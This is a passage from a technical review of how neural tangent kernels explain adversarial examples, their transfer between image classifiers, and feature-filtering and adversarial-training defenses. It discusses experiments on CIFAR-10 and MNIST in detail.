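The labels no longer appear in this formula. They determine whether a feature is useful, while the eigenvalue measures how much the inputs vary along the feature's direction. If the labels depend on a direction in which the inputs hardly vary, the model has to multiply that small variation by a large number to fit the labels. An attacker can then use the same multiplier to change the output a lot with a small perturbation in that direction.

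The distance is only an average, however, and one extreme example can inflate it. For the points (0.1, 1), (0.1, 1), (−0.1, −1) and (−10, 0.03), again with labels +1, +1, −1, −1, the first coordinate has an eigenvalue of about 100, almost entirely because of the last point, and the second has an eigenvalue of about 3. At $\epsilon = 0.32$, the accuracy of the feature with the larger eigenvalue falls from 100% to 25%, while the other feature's accuracy stays at 75%.

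The norm that limits the attack can also change the order. The formula measures distance in the Euclidean norm, but an $\ell_\infty$ attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. A feature that depends equally on all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 times more exposed to such an attacker than a feature whose gradient has the same Euclidean length but is concentrated on a single pixel value. The spread-out feature would need an eigenvalue 3,072 times larger to be equally safe.

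Tangent kernels are not linear either, so a feature's gradient varies from one input to another and the formula is at best a guide. Measurements are needed to check whether the pattern holds for real images.

### Measuring the first hundred features

Tsilivis and Kempe studied the features of seven infinite-width kernels, five from fully connected networks with one to five layers and two from convolutional networks. They used the same two tasks and perturbation bounds as in their transfer experiment. For each of the first 100 features, ordered by eigenvalue, they measured usefulness on held-out images and robustness under an FGSM attack computed from that feature.

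The features at the top of the spectrum tended to be the robust ones, for both datasets and all the architectures. Many features further down predicted the label better than guessing but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. This is direct evidence that the kernel machines, and so the wide networks that behave like them, contain useful but non-robust features. Earlier work had mostly inferred such features from their effects or assumed they exist.

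The result also suggests why the networks in the CIFAR-10 transfer experiment became less robust as they trained. They first fit the top features, which are relatively robust, and then improved their fit with features that are useful but easy to attack.

The robust features are robust only relative to the others, and no single feature would make a good classifier by itself. In the plots in Tsilivis and Kempe's supplement, single features reach at most about 80% accuracy on clean images of cars and airplanes, and at most about 60% under attack. A feature that gave every image the same sign would score 50% on both. On MNIST, where guessing gives 10%, no single feature gets much above 30% even on clean images.

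The measurements have two further weaknesses. First, robustness is defined by the worst perturbation within the bound, which FGSM may not find. A stronger attack could only lower the robustness figures, and might lower some more than others. Second, the usefulness score depends only on which output is largest (or on the sign, with two classes), so it ignores how much a feature contributes to the full prediction. A feature whose values are tiny everywhere can count as useful even though removing it would barely change the prediction.

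It is also unclear how many MNIST images were used in the measurements. The main text gives the full training set of 50,000, while the supplement gives a subset of 10,000. The difference probably matters little for the first few features, but it could matter for those with closely spaced eigenvalues.

### How similar are the features of different architectures?

Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the features are "surprisingly consistent across architectures". If they are, that could help explain why adversarial examples transfer, but the evidence is mostly visual. They plotted the input gradients of each kernel's first five features for one photograph of a car, and the images look alike across all seven kernels. The fourth feature seems to represent the dominant color and the fifth to respond to horizontal edges. The useful, non-robust features look like noise to humans.

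The other evidence comes from scatter plots of usefulness against robustness, which also look similar for different kernels on the same dataset. This shows that the kernels have similar proportions of robust and non-robust features, but not that the features are the same, because two different features can have the same accuracy, clean and under attack, while making mistakes on different images. Correlating the values of matching features over many test images, or comparing their gradients numerically, would be more informative.

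Even if the top features match, the match may come mostly from the images rather than the architectures. A fully connected kernel depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so its leading eigenvectors are likely to follow the directions in which the images vary most, whatever the network's depth. Any reasonable measure of similarity would pick up a difference as large as the dominant color of an image. The lower-ranked, non-robust features would be a better test of whether architectures share what an attacker exploits, but the gradient images offer little help with these because it is hard to tell by eye whether two noisy images match.

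### What theory says about the top of the spectrum

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, set out to prove that features at the top of the spectrum are more robust. Their result about tangent-kernel features takes the $f^{(i)}$ defined above and assumes that the kernel's input gradient does not change too abruptly from one input to the next. For a bounded perturbation $\delta$, they then show that

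$$\left|f^{(i)}(x+\delta) - f^{(i)}(x)\right| \le \frac{C}{\lambda_i}$$

where $C$ does not grow as the eigenvalue shrinks. Features with large eigenvalues can therefore change only a little. They checked this on a linear model with 1,000 random inputs in 100 dimensions, and the features with larger eigenvalues did move less.

The bound limits how far a feature's value can move, but accuracy depends on how that movement compares with the feature's distance from zero, so the bound doesn't prove that top features keep more of their accuracy. It also doesn't prove that features with small eigenvalues are fragile, because a loose upper limit allows large changes without implying them. In the four-point example, the ratio of the two limits is about 133, while the largest changes an attacker can cause, 0.08 and 1.6, differ by a factor of 20.

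Their main theorem is about a different kind of feature. It concerns a model $h(x) = \beta^\top\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ might be the activations of a network's last hidden layer and $\beta$ the final weights. The features are projections of $\phi(x)$ onto a few directions. The theorem assumes that the labels equal the model's output plus independent noise with mean zero and variance at most $\sigma^2$, and that moving an input by some distance moves $\phi(x)$ by at most $L$ times that distance. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$, with eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\mu_i$. If the projection keeps a set $S$ of these eigenvectors, and an attacker can move the input a Euclidean distance $\Delta$, the correlation with the label under attack is at least

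$$\sum_{i \in S} \mu_i\left(\beta^\top u_i\right)^2 \;-\; L\Delta\,\|\beta\|\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \beta^\top\Sigma\beta}$$

Keeping the eigenvectors with the largest scores $\mu_i(\beta^\top u_i)^2$ maximizes this lower bound. If projections onto other directions are also allowed, the best choice is the top eigenvectors of $\frac12(\beta\beta^\top\Sigma + \Sigma\beta\beta^\top)$, which must be decomposed separately for each class. Singh and colleagues use the simpler ranking because it needs only one eigendecomposition.

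The penalty for the attack, the term after the minus sign, is the same whichever eigenvectors one keeps. The ranking therefore depends only on the first term, the feature's correlation with the label on clean data, so the score can't be used to distinguish a robust feature from an equally useful non-robust one. Singh and colleagues present the link to correlation as good news, since the features they select as robust are also the most informative.

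The four-point example satisfies all the assumptions, with $\phi(x) = x$ and no noise, but the score ranks its features in the wrong order. The score is 0.25 for the robust feature $0.25x_1$ and 0.75 for the fragile feature $5x_2$, so selecting by score would keep the fragile one. With $\Delta = 0.32$, the lower bound for the fragile feature is −0.85, which matches its actual correlation under attack. The bound for the robust feature is −1.35, far below its actual correlation of 0.17.

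In a separate result on training, Singh and colleagues add that the directions with large eigenvalues, which gradient descent learns first, are robust only if they align with the true signal $\beta$. In the example, $\beta$ points almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the eigenvalue is small. Experiments are needed to determine whether $\beta$ aligns better with the large-eigenvalue directions for images.

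### Keeping only the robust kernel features

If a standard kernel machine contains both robust and non-robust features, an obvious defense is to delete the non-robust ones. In the four-point example, keeping only $0.25x_1$ raises accuracy under attack from 0 to 75% but lowers clean accuracy from 100% to 75%.

Tsilivis and Kempe tried the same thing on images. They ranked the features by their accuracy under attack on a validation set and rebuilt the kernel from the most robust ones, leaving their eigenvalues unchanged. They added features gradually, keeping between 5 and 30 in the MNIST plots. At each step they attacked the reduced model with perturbations computed from it and, separately, with ones transferred from the full kernel machine. They used both FGSM and a ten-step PGD attack.

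With cars and airplanes, the reduced models gained some robustness, which peaked at an intermediate number of features. With the ten digits, no number of features gave a model that was both reasonably accurate and robust. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of standard models are unlikely to be enough for robust classification, and that some change to the training data, such as adversarial training, seems necessary.

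One possible reason MNIST is harder here, though it is usually the easier dataset, is that its individual features have low accuracy. For linear features, if every feature classifies an image correctly and continues to do so under attack, their sum does too. But if each feature is correct on less than a third of the digits, many features have to be combined, and they will disagree about most images. The correct class then wins by a small margin, which is all an attacker needs to remove. The last point in the four-point example failed at $\epsilon = 0.2$ for this reason.

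Robust and non-robust features may also overlap rather than form two separate groups. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the non-robust features of networks rely on the same underlying patterns as the more robust ones. As evidence, it reports that a classifier trained on images in which only non-robust features were useful did well above chance on test images in which only robust features were useful. Kernel features are uncorrelated on the training set by construction, but two of them can still respond to the same part of an image.

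Deleting a feature is a crude way to limit its influence, and reducing its size may work better. Stopping training early does this automatically:

| Model in the four-point example | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 100% | 0% |
| Only $0.25x_1$ | 75% | 75% |
| Training stopped when $5x_2$ is 35% learned | 100% | 75% |

At that moment the model is $0.25x_1 + 1.75x_2$. The second term is just large enough for the model to classify the last point correctly, and still too small for the attacker to change its answers on the other three. This holds only within a narrow range, because the attack again defeats the model on all four points once $5x_2$ is more than about 38% learned. Tsilivis and Kempe's filtering experiment kept each feature at full size or removed it, so it did not test whether reweighting the same features would have done better on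 MNIST.

### Filtering the features of a trained network

Singh and colleagues apply the idea to ordinary trained networks. Their method, Robust Feature Inference, computes $\Sigma$ from the last hidden layer's activations on the training images. For each class, it uses that class's final-layer weights as $\beta$ and keeps the $K$ eigenvectors with the highest scores, where $K$ is normally the number of classes. It then projects the network's final-layer weights onto the span of the eigenvectors kept for any class. This happens once, after training, so classifying an image takes no longer than before.

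These features are closely related to kernel features. Training only the final layer would give the network the kernel $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$, and the nonzero eigenvalues of its Gram matrix would be those of $\Sigma$ times the number of training images. But unlike in Tsilivis and Kempe's experiment, training has already shaped $\phi$.

The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The attack is PGD with 40 steps and $\epsilon = 8/255$, recomputed for the projected network. IAT, C&W and TRADES are variants of adversarial training.

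| Training | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.3 | 88.5 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| PGD | 83.5 | 83.2 | 42.2 | 43.3 |
| IAT | 91.9 | 91.3 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| C&W | 85.2 | 84.9 | 40.1 | 42.3 |
| TRADES | 81.2 | 80.7 | 51.9 | 53.5 |

The projection adds one or two points to networks that were already robust. It does little for the standard network, which loses almost seven points of clean accuracy and still fails on more than 95% of attacked images. As with the MNIST result above, selecting among the features of a standard model does not produce a robust one. Projecting an earlier layer of the PGD-trained network lowered its accuracy under attack from 42.2% to 36.1%.

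Singh and colleagues also tested published robust models with AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. Projection raised the accuracy of a WideResNet trained on extra data from 59.5% to 60.7%. The strongest CIFAR-10 model they tried went from 67.31% to 67.29% with the default $K$, and to 67.50% with the best $K$ they found by searching. The projected WideResNet's 60.7% is hard to reconcile with its 60.2% under one of the four component attacks. An image should count as correctly classified under AutoAttack only if it survives all four, so AutoAttack accuracy should not exceed the accuracy under any one of them. The 0.5-point gap is almost half the reported 1.2-point gain.

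The transfer tests are more surprising. Perturbations computed from the projected C&W network reduced the original C&W network to 3.9% accuracy, while PGD applied directly to the original reduced it only to 40.0%. For the PGD-trained network, the figures were 34.8% and 42.2%. Perturbations computed from the original networks were less effective against the projected networks than perturbations computed from the projected networks themselves. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the projection does not merely hide the gradients an attacker needs. The transfer results also mean that the original networks are less robust than their "before" figures suggest, since any perturbation within the bound that fools a network counts against it. The true gain from the projection could therefore be larger than the table shows, though the projected networks might have similar weaknesses that a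 different attack would expose.

The larger gains that Singh and colleagues report for recalibrated networks, roughly 4 to 9 points, are less convincing. They recalibrated by temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by the same number. This cannot change which class has the highest score, so it cannot make a network more robust. But the accuracy of the projected PGD-trained network under attack rose from 43.3% to 50.1% after recalibration, most likely because the attack became less effective.

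### Whether single features transfer

None of these experiments shows that a perturbation aimed at one kernel feature of one architecture also fools another architecture. Tsilivis and Kempe compared features by appearance and accuracy, and Singh and colleagues transferred attacks only between complete networks. No published study seems to have tested transfer from single features.

The kernel formulas make such a test fairly straightforward. One could compute a perturbation from a single feature of a fully connected kernel, apply it to a convolutional kernel machine, and record whether the prediction changes and which of that machine's features change most. Below the first few eigenvalues, groups of neighboring features would be safer to use, because closely spaced eigenvalues make individual features unstable. Random perturbations of the same size would provide a baseline.

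If only the top features transferred, large-scale variation in the images that every kernel detects could explain this. Transfer from the useful, non-robust features would be better evidence for the account of Ilyas and colleagues, particularly if the perturbation mainly changed the corresponding features of the target. If the perturbation changed the target's prediction through unrelated features, the two models would be vulnerable to the same perturbation without sharing the feature.

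## Attacks from the kernels of trained ResNets

The wide two-layer networks kept almost the same tangent kernel throughout training, so an attacker could compute it in advance. The kernel of a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, changes a great deal in the early epochs. Loo and colleagues made perturbations from such a network's kernel at different points in training and applied them to the fully trained network. Perturbations from the initial kernel did not fool it at all, and those from later kernels were far less effective than perturbations from ordinary networks.

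Loo and colleagues suggest that the kernel and the network may rely on different features. But the models they compared also differ in how hard they are to attack. A kernel can also contain every feature a network uses and still combine them differently.

### Separating the kernel from the network

The experiment has two stages. In the first, a ResNet-18 trains on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) for $t$ epochs, where $t$ ranges from 0 to 100. The result is the parent network, with weights $w_t$. In the second stage, a linearized or a centered network built from the parent trains for another 100 epochs on clean images. The centered network is the linearized one without the parent's output:

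$$f_{\mathrm{cen}}(x) = \nabla_w f(x; w_t)^\top (w - w_t)$$

Both models use the parent's gradients at $w_t$, so their kernel is the parent's empirical kernel at epoch $t$ and stays fixed. To keep it fixed, Loo and colleagues also froze the running estimates of mean and standard deviation that the ResNet's batch normalization layers use to rescale activations. They froze these estimates after the first stage because changes in them would change the gradients.

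The linearized network starts the second stage with the parent's predictions and only has to correct the remaining errors. The centered network has to learn the whole classification from the kernel, so it isolates the kernel's effect.

Both models are linear only in the weights, unlike source models that researchers make more linear in their inputs to improve transfer.

### The transfer score

For each value of $t$, Loo and colleagues used PGD with $\epsilon = 4/255$ to compute perturbations of the test images from the ordinary network, the linearized network and the centered network. They applied all of them to the same target, the ordinary network after 100 epochs, and measured

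$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{borrowed}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{own}}}$$

All three accuracies are the target's, measured on clean images, on images perturbed using the source, and on images perturbed using the target itself. Suppose these are 95%, 38% and 0%. The source's perturbations lower the target's accuracy by 57 points and its own lower it by 95, so the score is 57/95 = 0.6. A score of 0 means that the source's perturbations don't lower the target's accuracy at all, and a score of 1 means that they lower it as much as the target's own do.

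The same score can correspond to very different drops in accuracy. Loo and colleagues also used adversarially trained targets, which on CIFAR-10 had about 82% clean accuracy and 52% under their own attack. For such a target, a score of 0.6 means a drop of only about 18 points.

The ordinary sources are also earlier versions of the target. A high score for the network at epoch 50 therefore shows that the target's weaknesses were already present halfway through training, but it doesn't show that an independently trained network would share them.

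### Which perturbations transferred

Perturbations from linearized networks transferred about as well as those from ordinary networks, but perturbations from centered networks were far less effective. These results held on both datasets and for both ordinary and adversarial training. At $t = 0$, where the source used the initial kernel, the perturbations did not transfer at all.

With ordinary training, transfer rose sharply over the first 15 epochs and then slowly declined. The decline must be for the centered networks, though Loo and colleagues don't name the type of source. The ordinary network's score has to end at 1, since at epoch 100 the source is the target. It can't have been higher earlier, because the target's own attack already reduces the target's accuracy to about zero. The linearized network should also end near 1, since by then it is almost identical to its parent. With adversarial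 training, the initial rise was slower.

The good transfer from linearized networks is little evidence about the kernel, because a linearized network's output includes its parent's output. Loo and colleagues measured the ratio of the squared size of the correction learned in the second stage to that of the parent's output, averaged over the test set. The ratio peaked for parents trained for about 10 to 15 epochs and was very small from about epoch 30. For parents trained at least that long, the linearized network's perturbations therefore come mostly from the parent.

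### The same kernel with a different function

If the second stage minimizes the squared error completely, we can write both models in closed form. For a single output, with $K_t$ as the kernel at epoch $t$, they are

$$f_{\mathrm{cen}}(x) = K_t(x,X)K_t(X,X)^{-1}Y$$

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = f(x;w_t) + K_t(x,X)K_t(X,X)^{-1}\left(Y - f(X;w_t)\right)$$

The difference between them is

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x) - f_{\mathrm{cen}}(x) = f(x;w_t) - K_t(x,X)K_t(X,X)^{-1}f(X;w_t)$$

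The last term is what the kernel machine would predict if we used the parent's outputs on the training images as its labels. The difference is the part of the parent's function that the kernel can't reconstruct from those outputs. It is zero on every training image, so the two models can give the same outputs there and still have different gradients. The actual second stage stopped after 100 epochs, so the formulas describe it only approximately.

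A model with three weights shows how this can happen. Its inputs have two coordinates, $u$ and $v$, and its output is $a(w_1u + w_2v)$. We start it at $a \approx 0.71$ and $w = (1, 1)$ and train it by gradient flow on a single example, the point (1, −1) with label +1. It ends at $a = 1$ and $w = (1.5, 0.5)$, where it fits the label exactly. The kernel at these weights is

$$K(x,x') = (w \cdot x)(w \cdot x') + a^2\, x \cdot x'$$

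The table compares the models under FGSM attacks on the training point. All three give it an output of 1.

| Model | Function | $\epsilon$ needed to fool the model itself | $\epsilon$ needed to fool the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | $1.5u + 0.5v$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linearized network | $1.5u + 0.5v$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Centered network | $0.83u - 0.17v$ | 1 | 1 |

The linearized network had no error left to correct, so it is the same function as its parent. The centered network's gradient has the opposite sign in the second coordinate, which makes its attack half as strong against the trained network. The centered network is also harder to fool with its own attack.

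The kernel in this example has all of the network's features. Its first term, $(w \cdot x)(w \cdot x')$, comes from a feature that is exactly the trained network's function. But the second term comes from other features that also fit the label, and the centered network mixes both kinds because that requires the smallest change in the weights.

A ResNet's output is linear in its last-layer weights, so the gradient with respect to those weights already contains everything needed to compute the output. A centered network could reproduce its parent exactly by setting $w - w_t$ equal to the parent's last-layer weights in that layer and to zero everywhere else, but training on clean images doesn't particularly favor this solution. The poor transfer is therefore compatible with a kernel that contains all the network's features, as long as the centered network weights them differently from its parent.

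*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) provides evidence that trained kernels contain the features that networks use. In two small networks that had learned a known algorithm for modular addition, the kernel's top eigenvectors aligned with the periodic functions that the algorithm uses. In the language model Gemma-3-270M, they aligned with grammatical features better than the main directions of variation in the model's activations did. These results make it less likely that the centered ResNets lacked the relevant features altogether, although none of the networks studied was an image classifier, and alignment doesn't show how much each feature contributes to a prediction.

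### Weak attacks from centered networks

Centered networks may also be poor sources because they are harder to attack. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the centered network classified about 41% of its own PGD images correctly, whereas the ordinary network had almost no robust accuracy. The score includes the images that the centered network classified correctly, even though the attack failed on them. Their perturbations might still fool the target, but we expect them to be less effective than perturbations that fool their source.

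The attacks may have failed because the centered network is robust within the bound, or because PGD didn't find perturbations that exist. Loo and colleagues acknowledge that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and is "unproven" against centered and linearized ones. In either case, we can't tell from a low transfer score whether the source and the target respond to the same patterns.

This also makes the decline in transfer after epoch 15 harder to interpret. The centered networks became more robust over the same period, so their attacks may have transferred less simply because the attacks were weaker. Loo and colleagues instead infer from the decline that the trained network's adversarial behavior is closer to some of the earlier kernels than to the final one.

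Better measurements could separate these explanations. One could count only the images that both models classify correctly before the attack and that fool the source model after it. Comparing the two models' input gradients, as Tsilivis and Kempe did for wide networks, would avoid the problem of failed attacks, at least near the clean images.

The centered networks may not have been the best kernel machines available, either. Their clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 85%, while the kernel machine that Engel and colleagues built from a trained ResNet-18 reached almost 93%. The comparison is rough because the parent networks and training methods were different, but the centered networks might have transferred better with a different second stage. Their robust accuracy also varied, with a reported spread of almost 10 points over three runs.

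### Why the initial kernel worked for wide networks

A weak attack is a less likely explanation for the initial kernel's failure. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the centered network with the initial kernel on every image (0% robust accuracy), but the same perturbations had no effect on the trained ResNet.

A simpler explanation is that this source was a bad classifier. Its clean accuracy was only 34%, where guessing gives 10%. We wouldn't expect to learn much from its gradients about a network that classifies most images correctly. Batch normalization may have made the classifier worse. At epoch 0 the running estimates have not yet been updated on any images, and unless Loo and colleagues set them separately, the second stage kept these uninformative values throughout.

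At $t = 0$, centering is the same operation Tsilivis and Kempe used when they subtracted their wide networks' initial output. Their kernel hardly changed during training, so what remained was almost exactly the initial kernel's prediction. In a ResNet, training changes the kernel greatly. The two results are consistent because the attack transfers if the kernel machine's function is close to the network's, which was not the case for the ResNet.

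At later values of $t$, centering subtracts everything the parent has learned as well as its random starting function, and the kernel then has to learn the task again. In the kernel regime this would make little difference, because the kernel would learn nearly the same function.

The experiments differ in more than architecture. The wide networks minimized squared error, while most people train classifiers with cross-entropy loss. This loss keeps falling as the correct class's output grows, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) reports that the empirical kernel diverges during training with this loss. In its experiment with two-dimensional inputs, the initial kernels of fully connected networks nearly converged as the width rose from 200 to 2,000, but the widest network's kernel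 moved far from its initial value over 10,000 epochs of training. A wide network's initial kernel may therefore become a worse guide to its adversarial examples if cross-entropy training continues long enough.

Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, doubt that the equivalence holds well in practice. When they added a layer to a network and made the corresponding change to its kernel, the two prediction errors did not change in the same way. This is a reason for caution about using kernels of different depths to explain transfer between finite networks of different depths, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns infinite width.

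The Neural Tangent Generalization Attack, which is based on the infinite-width kernel, does work on practical networks. It changes training images so that any model trained on them performs badly on clean ones. Hapuarachchi and Xiong review this attack and conclude that attacks based on tangent kernels transfer strongly between models. But this attack doesn't need the kernel's gradients to match those of a trained network, because the target learns from the altered images. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also find that the altered images are linearly separable, so even a linear classifier can tell the classes apart. Many architectures could learn such a simple pattern and little else, so the attack's success doesn't conflict with the ResNet result.

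### Adding up the kernels along the path

A network that leaves its initial kernel behind is still related to kernels, but to all the ones it had during training. If we integrate the earlier equation for how training changes the output, we get, for the squared error,

$$f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \eta \sum_i \int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\left(y_i - f_t(x_i)\right) dt$$

The final output is the starting output plus the sum, over training, of the kernel at each step multiplied by the errors remaining at that step. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, rewrites this for any differentiable loss as $f_T(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i a_i K^{\mathrm{path}}(x,x_i)$. The path kernel $K^{\mathrm{path}}$ is the integral of the tangent kernel over training, and $a_i$ is the average of the negative loss derivative on example $i$, weighted by the tangent kernel.

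In the three-weight model, $f_0$ is $0.71u + 0.71v$ and the part added by training is $0.79u - 0.21v$. Kernel regression gives $0.5u - 0.5v$ with the initial kernel alone and $0.83u - 0.17v$ with the final kernel alone. The part added by training lies between these two because training used all the kernels along the path. In this model, most of the mismatch with the centered network comes from the random starting function, but in a ResNet the kernels along the path differ much more.

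The formula also suggests why a ResNet's final kernel might matter so little. If every training error shrinks steadily and 90% of it is gone by epoch 15, all the kernels after epoch 15 together account for only the last 10% of the change in the training outputs. The final network is fragile even though its final kernel supports a more robust classifier. Loo and colleagues similarly attribute this to most of the network's function coming from earlier, less robust kernels.

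Domingos draws a stronger conclusion, that the result "casts doubt on the common view" that deep learning discovers new representations. In his view, gradient descent only selects from predefined features, which are the gradients of a function fixed by the architecture. This understates the role of training. The architecture determines the gradient at every setting of the weights, but training determines which settings the network visits, so nobody can compute the path kernel before training.

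There is also a technical problem, which Domingos acknowledges. The coefficients $a_i$ and the starting output depend on the new input $x$, because the average weights each moment of training by the similarity between $x$ and the training example. In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficients are the same for every input.

*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) obtains fixed coefficients by assuming that the loss derivative on each training example never changes sign. Each coefficient is then +1 or −1, and the size of the derivative becomes part of the kernel. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, object that the result is not a kernel. A kernel has to be symmetric, but the size of the derivative depends on only one of the two inputs, so swapping them can change their similarity.

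Bell and colleagues give a version that is exact even for the finite steps of real gradient descent. Within one step, the weights move in a straight line determined by the training gradients at the start of the step. The gradient at a test input changes along that line, so they average it over the step while holding the training gradients fixed. The result is a sum of kernel machines, one for each step.

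Combining these into a single kernel machine requires the loss derivative to stay constant throughout training. For cross-entropy, this holds if we define the network's output as the logarithm of the class probabilities, since the loss is then the negative of the correct class's output. The gradients of the log-probabilities, and therefore the kernel, then contain the information about how wrong the network is on each example. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the gradient of its log-probability approaches zero.

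The exact path kernel reproduced a small network's output to machine precision when averaged over 100 points within each training step. The test data were three classes of random points in 100 dimensions, with 1,000 points per class. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the kernel was averaged over 200 points per step. With a single point, which corresponds to the earlier approximations, the predictions clearly did not match the network's output. The method also requires a copy of the network's weights from every training step.

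The path kernel offers no advantage as a tool for attacks. It computes the same function as the network, so its adversarial examples transfer perfectly, but computing it requires the network's weights from throughout training, and an attacker with the final weights could attack the network directly. The path kernel is more useful for finding out when the network became vulnerable. One could stop the sum at different epochs and measure how much each part of training contributed to the final input gradient. This would test whether the kernels from around epoch 15 dominate, without retraining centered networks that may be hard to attack.

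### How faithful is a single trained kernel?

Despite the transfer results, the kernel at the end of training predicts a network's classifications quite well. Engel and colleagues compared the probabilities that the network and the kernel machine assigned to the correct class of each test image. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if both models rank all the images in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.776, which means that both models ranked about 89% of all pairs of images in the same order. The correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across the eight combinations of model and dataset in their main comparison.

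They also compared different kernels for the same network and found that accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity. Three of the kernels they tried on the ResNet-18 gave these results:

| Kernel | Accuracy relative to the network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Trace kernel: tangent kernels of the ten class outputs, summed and normalized | −0.30 points | 0.776 |
| Projected pseudo-kernel: tangent kernel of the summed class outputs, compressed by a random projection | −0.30 points | 0.407 |
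| Last-layer kernel: inner product of the final activations | −0.20 points | 0.630 |

The first two are equally accurate, but one follows the network's confidence much more closely. The last-layer kernel comes closest to the network's accuracy but is less faithful than the trace kernel.

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) uses kernel regression to predict critical temperatures of materials. In two comparisons, the trained kernel had errors of 2.24 and 7.61 kelvin, close to the network's 2.11 and 7.20, while the untrained kernel had errors of 21.7 and 31.9. This is good evidence that training puts most of the useful information into the kernel, and it fits the initial kernel's poor accuracy on CIFAR-10. But similar errors don't show that the trained kernel and the network make the same predictions, let alone have the same gradients.

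Even a rank correlation on ordinary test images is weak evidence of how the models respond to perturbations. Engel and colleagues' kernel machines closely resemble the final centered ResNets, because both use the kernel from the end of training and learn the training labels from scratch. Such a machine can match the network's confidence on clean images fairly well even if its adversarial examples transfer badly.

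Engel and colleagues tested altered images, but not adversarial ones. They trained a 21-layer network on data in which a tenth of the images carried a yellow square and a false label, so the network learned to give that label to any image with the square. The trace kernel's rank correlation fell from 0.64 on clean images to 0.57 on test images with the square. Without normalization, the same kernel's correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.13. One of the projected kernels became more faithful on images with the square, but the trace kernel's results show that fidelity on clean images doesn't guarantee fidelity on modified ones.

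Other researchers use the trained kernel only to describe small changes around a network. *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) linearizes a network at selected training epochs and treats the change in its weights as random. The average prediction is then the network's own output, and the kernel determines how predictions vary around it. Like a linearized ResNet, this model keeps the parent network's function, so the kernel doesn't have to reproduce it.

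One could also train a kernel machine on the ResNet's outputs for a large set of additional images instead of on the training labels. Because the kernel's features already contain the network's function, the kernel machine's perturbations should transfer almost perfectly with enough images. If a moderate number were enough, the centered networks' poor transfer would mostly result from how they weighted features that the ResNet also uses.

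## How adversarial training changes the kernel

A centered network can be harder to fool than the ResNet that supplied its kernel. Robustness might therefore depend on the kernel, which determines the available features, or on the classifier that training fits on top of it, which determines how much weight each feature gets. Adversarial training could change either. If it mainly changes the kernel, robust networks have learned different features from ordinary ones, but if it mainly changes the classifier, they may weight nearly the same features differently.

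Researchers have measured how the kernel changes during adversarial training and have also trained new classifiers on frozen kernels. The second approach gives more direct evidence, but its highest robustness figure was measured with an attack that may not work properly against these classifiers.

### Measuring a kernel during training

The usual way to compare two kernels is to compute both Gram matrices on the same images and take the kernel distance

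$$d(K_1,K_2) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two tables. The norm $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The distance is therefore 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two tables. Multiplying a kernel by a positive constant does not change this distance, so researchers say a kernel "rotates" when the distance changes and grows when its norm increases.

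Two other measures describe how the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of one Gram matrix are spread out. Concentration on the top $p$ eigenvectors is their share of the squared eigenvalues. Effective rank treats the eigenvalues as probabilities and measures how evenly they are distributed:

$$C_p = \frac{\sum_{i \le p}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad R = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \quad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

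The effective rank is 1 if only one eigenvalue is nonzero and equals the number of images if all eigenvalues are the same.

### Faster rotation and less growth

Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, once on clean images and once on PGD examples with $\epsilon = 8/255$. They tracked the empirical kernel on a single batch of 250 images. During adversarial training, the perturbations of those images also change, so the kernel can change because of the weights or because of its inputs.

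Under both standard and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed. Under adversarial training it rotated further but settled much earlier, after a few epochs, and it also stopped growing. The standard kernel kept growing until late in training, and its norm ended orders of magnitude larger. The top 20 eigenvalues also made up a larger share of the sum of squared eigenvalues in the adversarial kernel. A smaller network on MNIST behaved similarly.

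Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the adversarial kernel grows less because a robust model should be more cautious about treating two images as similar. But growth alone only makes training faster, and cannot make a fully trained kernel machine more or less robust. For example, doubling every kernel value leaves the prediction $K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}Y$ unchanged because the two factors of 2 cancel.

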